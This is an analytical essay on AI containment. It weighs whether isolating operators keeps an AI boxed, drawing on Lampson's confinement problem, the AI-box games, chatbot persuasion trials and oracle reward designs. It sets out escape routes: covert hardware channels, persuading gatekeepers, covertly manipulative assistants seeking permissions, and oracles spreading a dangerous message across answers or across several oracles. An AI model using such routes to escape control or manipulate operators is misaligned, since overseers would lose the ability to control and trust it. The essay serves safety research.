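# Can an AI be contained by isolating its operators from it?

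## The argument that isolated operators keep an AI contained

AI containment is the attempt to keep an AI from affecting the world except through channels its developers have approved. Writers also call it boxing or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list all three words as keywords for their guidelines on containment software. Developers might want to contain a system they have built, or expect to build, because they cannot vouch for its aims but would still like to study or use it.

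One version of the argument is that an AI on a sealed computer can do little by itself, so the danger is that it persuades someone to connect it to something. On this view, it cannot persuade its operators if they see little or nothing of what it produces. The AI boxing entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed the problem, gives the common version, that a physically isolated and restricted AI is harmless even if its aims are unfriendly. The entry lists two challenges, stopping the AI from acting on the world and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out, and describes long-term success at both as doubtful.

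### A sealed adviser

We can imagine a very capable adviser, whose loyalty is doubtful, locked in a room. A clerk, the only person with a key, passes questions through a slot in the door, and the adviser passes answers back.

The locked room with its one approved slot represents the containment. The clerk is the *operator*, a person who runs the AI, reads its output or can grant it actions, called the gatekeeper in role-play games about the problem. The slot is a *channel*, meaning any path by which information leaves or enters, intended or not. If the adviser taps on the water pipes, or varies the timing of answers in a pattern that a friend in the street can read, that is a *covert channel*, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. The room is a *black box* if its operators see neither its workings nor most of its output, as when the clerk cannot see inside and gets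 only an occasional slip of paper. *Informational isolation* means cutting or narrowing the flow of information, either at the slot between the adviser and the clerk or at the front door of the building, between the clerk and the town.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI can affect the world only through machines or through people.
2. Isolation closes every route through machines.
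3. Operators who receive nothing persuasive from the AI cannot be persuaded by it.
4. Isolated operators receive nothing persuasive from the AI.
5. So the AI is contained.

Premise 1 holds as long as "machines" includes everything physical, such as the network cable and the heat, noise and timing of the hardware. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says a confined AI might manipulate its own hardware to create a covert channel, even when that hardware is isolated from everything else. But this broad definition makes premise 2 much harder to satisfy, because the builders have to block the heat, noise and timing channels as well as unplug the cable.

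Premise 2 therefore assumes that the builders can list all the paths. An air gap (no network connection between a computer and the outside) closes the most obvious ones. A sandbox (a software environment that restricts what a program can reach) closes some others, but neither comes with a proof that the list is complete.

Premise 3 is close to a tautology, and nobody disputes it. But the conclusion depends on the stronger claim that persuasion is the only way people can carry an AI's influence out of the box, which is false. The clerk can leave the door unlocked by mistake, or open it because a rival of her employer has paid her. She can also simply do her job, which is to hand the adviser's answer to someone who acts on it. If an engineer builds a bridge from a bad drawing, the bridge falls down whether or not the drawing came with a persuasive letter. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*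 (2017) points out that even an AI in a box with no technical flaws still affects the world through its answers.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, premise 4. It assumes either that someone can hold back persuasive material while letting useful material through, or that the operators will manage without any material. Persuasive material here has to include any output that would move an operator to grant something she ought to refuse. That covers more than rhetoric, because a correct proof or a drug design that works in the laboratory also persuades. To spot such outputs in advance, she would need to know what she ought to refuse, and that is often what she wanted the AI's help with.

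### Four arrangements that go by the name of isolation

People use the word for at least four different set-ups, and the argument fits some of them much better than others.

The simplest way to isolate operators is to show them none of the AI's output. That alone makes premise 4 true, but it also makes the AI useless.

A milder arrangement lets a few bits through. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and *n* bits can pick out one message from 2ⁿ. Ten bits therefore allow 1,024 different messages, far fewer than a page of ordinary prose allows. The hope is that a very short message has no room for an argument. This is hard to test against a very capable AI, so *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* assumes the worst case, in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would eventually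 bring about its release. The paper then looks for designs that are still safe and useful.

Other designers isolate the operator from the outside world instead of from the AI. Their operator may read everything, but sits in a sealed room and can pass almost nothing out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and the later *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) both describe such a room, with a cap on the number of bits the operator can send out during an episode, a bounded stretch of interaction after which the AI's reward can no longer change. The AI may persuade this operator of anything. Premise 4 is false of this arrangement, and its safety depends instead on a persuaded operator being unable to act on the world in time for the AI to gain by it.

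The fourth version of the argument uses homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes how developers could use it to box an AI. The AI's predictions and actions come out encrypted, and a human operator with the secret key decrypts them only when he chooses. In the example, the adviser's letters now reach the clerk in sealed envelopes. They can't influence her while they stay sealed, but once she opens one, it can influence her as before. Encryption therefore controls who reads the output and when, but not how it affects the reader.

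The claim that an isolated AI cannot manipulate its operators is therefore correct for the bricked-up slot, a guess for the ten bits, and irrelevant to the glass room.

### From Lampson to Yampolskiy

The problem of containing a program is older than any serious worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing information to its owner or anyone else but the customer. He sorted the leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that others can read. It can misuse a legitimate channel, for instance by encoding a few bits in the size of the bill that its owner must receive. Or it can use a covert channel, such as its effect on the load of a shared computer, which another program can observe. A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable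 code will get a message through as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

Lampson also stated a rule that would be sufficient to confine a program. The program keeps no memory from one use to the next and calls no other program. He named the second condition total isolation but called it "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His substitute was masking, in which the customer, rather than the program, determines everything that goes into each channel. For example, the customer works out the bill and the owner accepts or rejects it, much as firms do with purchase orders. Where enforcing this would be too burdensome, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to a Purdue University lecture's summary, he argued that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with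 little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, which counts against premise 2.

Lampson's problem differs greatly from AI containment in who can safely receive the output. His confined program may tell the customer anything, because the only danger is in what reaches third parties. A confined AI, however, can escape through the person who receives its legitimate output. Masking does not prevent this, because an operator who determined the content of the answers beforehand would have no reason to ask.

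K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation* (1986), outlined a sealed laboratory in which a researcher could build molecular machines freely. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why such a seal looks feasible. For a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity can incinerate the device. Drexler also proposed confining machines more capable than humans, so that people could study and safely use their outputs. A thick wall does not help much with this second proposal, because the outputs are meant to pass outside it.

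In 2008, Nick Bostrom proposed the oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is answering questions. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already argued in 1993 that confinement was intrinsically impractical. He described a man locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge thought that the prisoner, given some years of his own time, would surely come up with helpful advice that would also free him.

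The word "leakproof" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, lists the rules he proposed: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills" (exits from the simulation, after the film *The Matrix*), give it no external input, and go slow. People outside would watch the simulation, but the AI would have no way to discern their reactions. Chalmers published the full argument in 2010. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defined the task as the AI Confinement Problem and connected it to the older security question. He reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, then proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that it might delay the harmful effects of superintelligence while people drew some benefit from it. In *On Controllability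 of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy wrote that restricted environments, off-switches and similar measures are generally agreed to be temporary at best.

### Use against isolation

Chalmers introduced the ideal of a leakproof system largely to criticize it. He argued that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI must have some effect on people to be useful or even interesting to them. At a minimum, they must observe it, and as soon as they do, information passes from its world to theirs.

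Chalmers then added that humans control the exit. The creators will presumably be able to give the AI more access, and much of the benefit they hope for depends on their doing so. An AI that can talk to them can describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die in the meantime. An AI that cannot talk to them but has read human texts could model their psychology and, while they observe it, behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out. Chalmers therefore concluded that information must be kept from leaking in as well as out. Even then, the design of the simulated world would contain hints about its designers. Present-day language models fail the condition that no information leak in, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing.

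The core of the objection does not depend on superintelligence. If the operators' later decisions do not depend on the AI's output, they would have made the same decisions with the machine switched off, and they have gained nothing from running it. If their decisions do depend on the output, the AI can affect the world through them. Any useful output is therefore a channel, and an AI with no output has no use. The owners of an otherwise sealed machine could still learn something from the electricity bill, such as what the machine costs to run, but Lampson had already counted the bill as a channel.

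The dilemma shows only that an AI cannot be of use while having no influence at all. How dangerous a given amount of influence is depends on the AI. A pocket calculator's display also influences human decisions, and nobody fears it. Chalmers himself thought the prospects were better for early systems, which people could probably observe for a while without handing over control. Similarly, *AGI Safety Literature Review* says that boxing may be infeasible for a highly intelligent system but still useful for constraining more limited ones. The essay *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* bases a research plan on this idea, arguing that containment protocols can make an unsafe AI safe to interact with if its intelligence is within a certain range. That seems the most defensible form of the proposal, but it requires the operators to know that their system is still within the range, which is hard to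 judge if the AI shows them very little.

Lampson's less demanding option is to allow some output but limit the amount. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting the number of bits leaked does not necessarily limit the harm. Unlike an ordinary leaky program, a strategic one can select the most damaging fact in a confidential file, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, and use its whole allowance to leak it. If the sender and receiver share enough background knowledge, they can settle on the same fact without communicating beforehand, and in the extreme case one bit is enough to convey it. A limit on leakage therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared knowledge needed to single out a harmful fact, or the limit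 is below the information content of the most harmful fact available.

This result applies only in part to an honest operator, however. Schroeder de Witt's receiver is the sender's partner, while an honest operator has no secret understanding with the AI and decodes nothing. But she has usually decided beforehand what she will do if the answer is yes and what she will do if it is no, so one bit is enough to determine which plan she carries out. If she asked whether a new reactor design is safe to build, a false yes could lead to an unsafe reactor. The harm a short answer can do depends on what its readers have already decided to do with it, and nobody can work that out from the answer's length.

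## Whether operators can be persuaded

The case for isolating operators from an AI rests on the suspicion that people are worse at refusing requests than they expect to be. If operators could reliably refuse whatever the AI asked for, they wouldn't need to be isolated. Some of the evidence comes from role-playing games that people have played since 2002, mostly in secret. The rest comes from controlled experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, on how much chatbots can change people's opinions and choices.

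### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented the AI-box game to settle an argument about whether a sealed AI with one text channel to its programmers is safe. The other side said it is, because a person who has decided not to release the AI "can always just say no". Yudkowsky thought that a mind far more capable than a human one would make the person want to release it. Since no such mind existed, he played the part himself. In the game, two people meet in a private text chat for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper doesn't release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum.

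Most of the rules favour the gatekeeper, who may resist with good logic, bad logic or flat refusal. The gatekeeper may also drop out of character and has the final word in any dispute about the rules. The AI player may lie but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must choose release knowingly and voluntarily, so tricks don't count. But the gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, can't consult anyone else, and must accept whatever results the AI player reports for any test within the story. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

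Yudkowsky's own page lists two games, one against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and one against David McFadzean that July with $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, though he says he had followed the ones that apply to the AI.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites these results and says that others replicated them, but it omits Yudkowsky's losses. He played three more games for larger sums, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. The gatekeeper he beat in that series later described entering the game curious about his methods and intending to ignore the money, and doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

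Other people's records are just as mixed. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two victories in 2013, but one was as the gatekeeper, against a player called Fjoelsvider. Tuxedage had lost as the AI that January, and won two more games and lost two more by the end of the year. The final tally of three wins and three losses must leave out the gatekeeper win. More recently, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described giving in to a housemate called Ra after a session of well over two hours. Datawitch had been certain of winning, and no money was at stake.

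| AI player | Games | Gatekeeper gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, small stakes | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, larger stakes | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage | 6 | 3 |
| Fjoelsvider | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 |

### What the games are worth as evidence

Seven releases in thirteen games can't be treated as a success rate. Yudkowsky played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded to release the AI. Most later gatekeepers were volunteers from the same online community, some of them curious about how anyone could lose. We also don't know how many games went unreported. A commenter on Datawitch's post who had won as gatekeeper, and had never thought it worth reporting, suspected publication bias. Another had won easily against a friend in about 2015. A third offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could get released, and predicted that nobody would accept.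 Tuxedage, who was charging $300 a game plus $450 for a win and so had reason to advertise the AI's chances, wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception was a statistical anomaly.

Because players keep the transcripts secret, outsiders also can't rule out a bribe, or a gatekeeper who gave way in order to publicize the danger of AI. Players argue, reasonably, that anyone who reads a transcript will say the winning approach would not have worked on them, and that people say more in private. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and report only on whether there had been a bribe or a deliberate loss. Something close to this happened after Tuxedage beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Another forum member read the log and confirmed that the game had followed the rules, but this didn't explain why SoundLogic gave way.

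Role-play probably makes gatekeepers easier to persuade. Datawitch knew that letting Ra out would harm nobody, and a person with nothing to lose is free to find an argument interesting. Yudkowsky's losses at higher stakes are consistent with this, although three games are too few to establish a trend.

Using a human in place of the AI has the opposite effect. Ra had only one evening and could only type, while Datawitch points out that a real operator would face a much more capable persuader in eight-hour shifts. It is unclear how much the extra capability would add. A commenter on Tuxedage's post argued that a far less capable mind can sometimes hold out through stubbornness, comparing the gatekeeper to a two-year-old who won't eat vegetables.

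Defenders of the games reply that the games were meant to refute the claim "I can always just say no", not to measure how often gatekeepers give in. They argue that one sincere gatekeeper giving in to a mere human is enough to refute it. One commenter applied this argument to AI companies, whose staff read a model's output before approving it for release and, in the commenter's view, overestimate their own ability to resist persuasion.

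Datawitch felt sure and lost, so an operator's confidence is weak evidence that they will hold out. This doesn't show that most people would give in to a good enough persuader, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But a containment plan that relies on resolve works only if its operators never give in, so even a few genuine failures count against it.

When asked later, SoundLogic said that, after a fair bit of thought, the decision to release Tuxedage no longer seemed right, but that it had been more than a momentary lapse. A real operator who changed their mind a week after releasing an AI would usually be too late to undo it.

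### Trials of persuasion in conversation

Controlled trials avoid most of these flaws. Researchers assign people to conditions at random, recruit hundreds or thousands of them, and publish the method.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a human or with Claude, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input might not help them.

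Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some of those choices were ordinary errors, since people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so the drop in accuracy is a better measure of deception. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the humans' by 8.

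Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Claude started about 13 points above the human level and lost about 1 point per question, leaving a lead of around 4 points by the tenth. Almost all of this decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline.

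This is good news for operators, because it suggests that people learn to discount a persuader that misleads them. But these quiz takers had many chances to catch Claude lying, since it lied about half the time and they often knew the answers. An AI that needed only one particular permission could give good advice for months and mislead its operator once.

The largest trials are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people retained 36%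 to 42% of the original effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with laypeople, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence,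 and the fundraisers raised it by 7.

The AI's lead seems to have come from producing more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Five to ten months later, its effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could not detect an effect on a new decision to donate.

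AI has not been more persuasive than humans in every comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a trial with 5,198 people in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a video of a human advocate had about the same effect on attitudes to immigration. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results differed widely between studies and context explained much of the difference.

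Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults could sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures, and there was no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did.

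### Trials in which the AI has a hidden aim

In the political trials, the AI argues openly for a position. A contained AI might instead pose as a helpful assistant. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 people discussed hypothetical dilemmas with either a neutral assistant or one with a covert aim. In emotional dilemmas, 42% of responses shifted to a harmful option after talking with the manipulative assistant, compared with 13% after talking with the neutral one. In financial dilemmas, about 60% shifted, compared with roughly a third. Even so, at least three quarters of every manipulated group called the assistant helpful.

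In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The comparison group read cards that made a similarly one-sided case. The model strongly affected investment choices, including whether people staked a real bonus. Its effect was weaker on public policy and weakest on health supplements, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. In the policy study, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing manipulative language from about 9% to 30% but did not make the model significantly more successful. An operator who watched only for manipulative language could therefore miss much of the influence.

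*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) includes the task most like an operator's decision. In one of its four scenarios, a coding assistant helped people set up a website while secretly trying to get permission to read and change files throughout their home directory. Across the four scenarios, which 120 people tried, people made the choice the model was steering them toward 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second model privately warned them about manipulation. The 65.4% figure overstates the effect of persuasion, since some people would have made the same choice anyway. The people setting up a website were also ordinary volunteers, whereas an operator would have a standing order to refuse.

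### From a changed opinion to an opened box

An average shift of 12 points is weak evidence of whether a particular operator will grant a particular forbidden request. On a scale of willingness from 0 ("never") to 100 ("at once"), an operator who starts at 2 and moves up by 12 still refuses. Most participants in the trials started with room to shift and had almost nothing to lose by doing so. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than releasing a system one believes to be dangerous. In these respects the trials probably make operators look easier to persuade than they are.

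Operators would also differ from volunteers in selection and training. Babcock and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, note that very few people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so developers can screen and train them carefully. That seems right, but none of these trials trained the people targeted for persuasion.

The closest substitute for isolating operators is warning them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. With no warning, opinion shifted by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When participants were also told which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue,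 and that it had been instructed to hide its purpose, the shift fell by half, to 6.3 points. An operator would usually know less than these participants did, because the AI's aim would be uncertain.

Professional status does not guarantee resistance to persuasion either. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned in 2022 to test whether the company's conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. During this work, he became convinced that it was sentient. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and Lemoine had simply talked to it at length, without the assigned positions or instructions to persuade used in the later trials.

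One man's change of mind doesn't show how common such cases are. But together with the petition results, it suggests that developers should screen for operators who already half believe that the AI deserves more freedom, because conversation may mainly move people to act when they are already sympathetic. A test of general stubbornness might not identify these operators.

Time works against the operators. The trials gave the AI about ten minutes, while a contained system might have years. Suppose that an operator has a probability *p* of giving way in any one session, and that the sessions are independent. The probability of at least one release in *n* sessions is then

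1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of persuading an operator in one session, is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent sessions is about 63%. Four operators with one session each per working day would hold about that many in a year. Nobody has measured *p* for trained operators, and it may be far smaller. Real sessions also aren't independent, since someone who has refused a hundred times may find the next refusal easier, or may be worn down. Still, a refusal rate that would be excellent in a trial could be too low to contain an AI over many sessions. The fading of persuasive effects over several months is reassuring about elections but helps little here, because the operator only has to stay persuaded long enough to grant the request.

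The persuader would probably be stronger too, since developers have most reason to contain systems more capable than those in the trials. It is hard to say how much stronger. In the 2025 political trials, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. Training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect, raising one small model from about 6 points to 9. These figures don't suggest that a somewhat larger model could control a person's mind, but they come from models arguing about British politics and are weak evidence about a system with abilities that no current model has.

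Finally, how easily an operator can be persuaded depends largely on her job. An operator who may never grant a request can ignore every argument. The box games allowed gatekeepers to do this, but some still failed to. A more useful operator will have to grant some requests, for a dataset or a test run, and refuse others. That takes judgement, which is easier to influence than a flat rule. In the trials with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. An expert operator would probably be better at spotting false claims in her own field.

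### How much isolation would reduce persuasion

The evidence, including the box games, is strong enough to reject any design that depends on one person's determination, but too limited to show that a trained operator would probably give way.

Whether isolation works better than relying on operators' resolve depends on how strict it is, and the trials give a rough idea of what milder forms would achieve. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes that developers should not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. In the 2025 political trials, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Replacing conversation with one-way reading would therefore leave about two thirds of the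 persuasive effect. Limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed, as in the trials with debaters, left about 70%.

Keeping the AI ignorant of its operators, as Chalmers recommended, may matter less than he thought, at least for present models. In the political trials, giving models personal information about the people they were talking to increased persuasion by less than 1 point. Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant benefit in a much smaller study.

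All these percentages describe volunteers' opinions or choices, and there is no reason to expect them to carry over exactly to forbidden acts. But they suggest that moderate restrictions weaken persuasion without coming close to preventing it. Much tighter limits might work better, but none of these trials tested an AI that could send only a word or a number. The games above also didn't test the simpler safeguard of not letting any one person open the box alone. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try, and suggested allowing much more time for it.

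## Limiting what operators read

None of the persuasion trials limited an AI's output to a word or a number. Research on oracles, Bostrom's question-answering AIs, covers that case, but so far mostly through mathematics rather than trials with volunteers. Sarma and Hay (2017) note in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that some researchers hope an oracle could help people design safer AIs before anyone knows how to give an AI acceptable values.

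In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". Even altruistic operators would not be safe, they argued, because the oracle could offer them an end to poverty and disease. Sarma and Hay list controls that researchers had proposed by 2017. Besides physical barriers, these included allowing only "yes" and "no" as answers, running the oracle inside a simulated world, and resetting it after every question so that it couldn't manipulate a person over many sessions.

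### One answer that opens the box

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017; a version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*) starts by assuming a perfect barrier that lets out only the oracle's answers. The oracle might still use those answers to bribe or blackmail its operators, or to feign benevolence. It might also give answers that lead to its release without persuading anyone to release it. Good investment advice, for instance, could enrich someone who already wants to set it free.

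In their model, the operator asks a question and the oracle picks one output from the set *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. If it picks any of the first *n*, the episode ends. If it picks *e*, someone eventually releases it, and it receives the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks *e*.

Nobody knows whether a real system would have such an output or could find it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume both because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe with a weaker oracle. Under these assumptions, removing most of the dangerous outputs doesn't help if one remains. A program that chose at random among a million outputs would pick a single dangerous one about once in a million questions, but a maximiser that recognises it would pick it the first time.

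Designers can remove *e* from the possible outputs, or make sure the oracle gains nothing from choosing it. The paper proposes one design of each kind.

### A fixed list of answers

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can give only answers from a fixed list, which its operators have checked for anything that might lead to its release. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter messages.

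Suppose the list names 32 companies, and the operators want to know which one's shares will do best over the next week. They read the oracle's answer, act on it if they like, and at the end of the week give it the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1).

Here *o* is the company the oracle named, |*L*| is the number of companies on the list, and *r*(*o*) is that company's rank at the end of the week. Naming the best performer earns 31/31, or 1. Naming the tenth best earns 22/31, about 0.71, and naming the worst earns 0.

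The operators must settle this reward before they ask anything else, and the oracle must maximize only that reward. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message over a series of answers, each harmless alone. Even a yes-or-no oracle can pass on a whole computer program if someone asks it about the program one bit at a time.

Several oracles can produce the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Five bits allow 2⁵ = 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle can give 32 safe answers, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages. An operator who has vetted both lists has read 64 short messages but none of the combinations, which could be unsafe even though each half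 is safe.

If the operators can check the first half of the answer on its own, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. But if they can't judge the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and gain from the release that follows. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions with small parts that someone can verify individually before moving on.

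The low-bandwidth oracle also has a weakness unrelated to escape. People read its answer before they know whether it is right, so the answer can make itself true. An oracle asked which of 32 banks will fail this month could name a healthy one and start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer when the oracle is silent is still the best answer when it responds. "Which day next week will be the wettest?" qualifies because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

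Some useful questions have no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. If the oracle picks a research project to fund, the project's success means little without a comparison. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two results, which people may judge subjectively. This allows a much wider range of questions, but it makes the reward depend on human opinion again. The oracle then has a reason to pick the project that will most impress the judges, which may not be the best one.

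### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Shutting an oracle down before anyone reads its answer removes its reason to manipulate the reader. But if it never receives a reward, it has no reason to answer well either, much as Chalmers's dilemma would predict. The *counterfactual oracle* avoids this by rewarding a small random sample of answers that nobody ever reads. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about a quantity that they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
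2. The oracle produces its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether an *erasure* happens. The chance is small, say 1 in 100.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real result, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

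The reward is

*R* = *I*_E *S*(*F*, *o*).

*F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer. *I*_E equals 1 if the erasure, *E*, happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster expects the highest score when it reports what it believes.

A common example is the negative squared error, *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose the oracle thinks that profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability. If it answers 6, it is out by 2 either way and scores −4. If it answers 7, it scores −9 or −1, which averages −5, and if it answers 8 the average is −8. In general, writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the expected score is

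𝔼(*S*) = −Var(*F*) − (𝔼(*F*) − *o*)².

The first term, the variance of *F*, measures how uncertain the quantity is. If the answer can't affect *F*, the oracle controls only the second term, which is highest when *o* = 𝔼(*F*).

The counterfactual oracle's expected reward has one part for erasures and one for everything else:

𝔼(*R*) = P(*E*) × 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*) + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0.

The second part is always zero. P(*E*), the probability of an erasure, is fixed by the random draw, so the oracle can raise its reward only by raising its expected score in the cases where an erasure happens. In those cases nobody reads *o*, so *o* can't change *F*. Because the scoring rule is proper, the best answer is

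*o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*),

the expected value of *F* given that nobody sees the answer. Writing *e* instead earns nothing. If people read it, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, and if they don't, it persuades nobody.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this using two modes. In "read mode" the answer can influence the world, but the reward is always zero. In "reward mode" the oracle is rewarded for accuracy, but nobody sees the answer. The oracle therefore can't influence the world when it has an incentive to. This works only if the mode is set by a random draw that the oracle can't affect. With squared error, for example, the best possible score in an erasure is zero, which the oracle always gets in read mode, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would have a reason to do so.

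### When the forecast changes the result

An answer that would be correct if nobody read it may be wrong once somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of *o*, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*.

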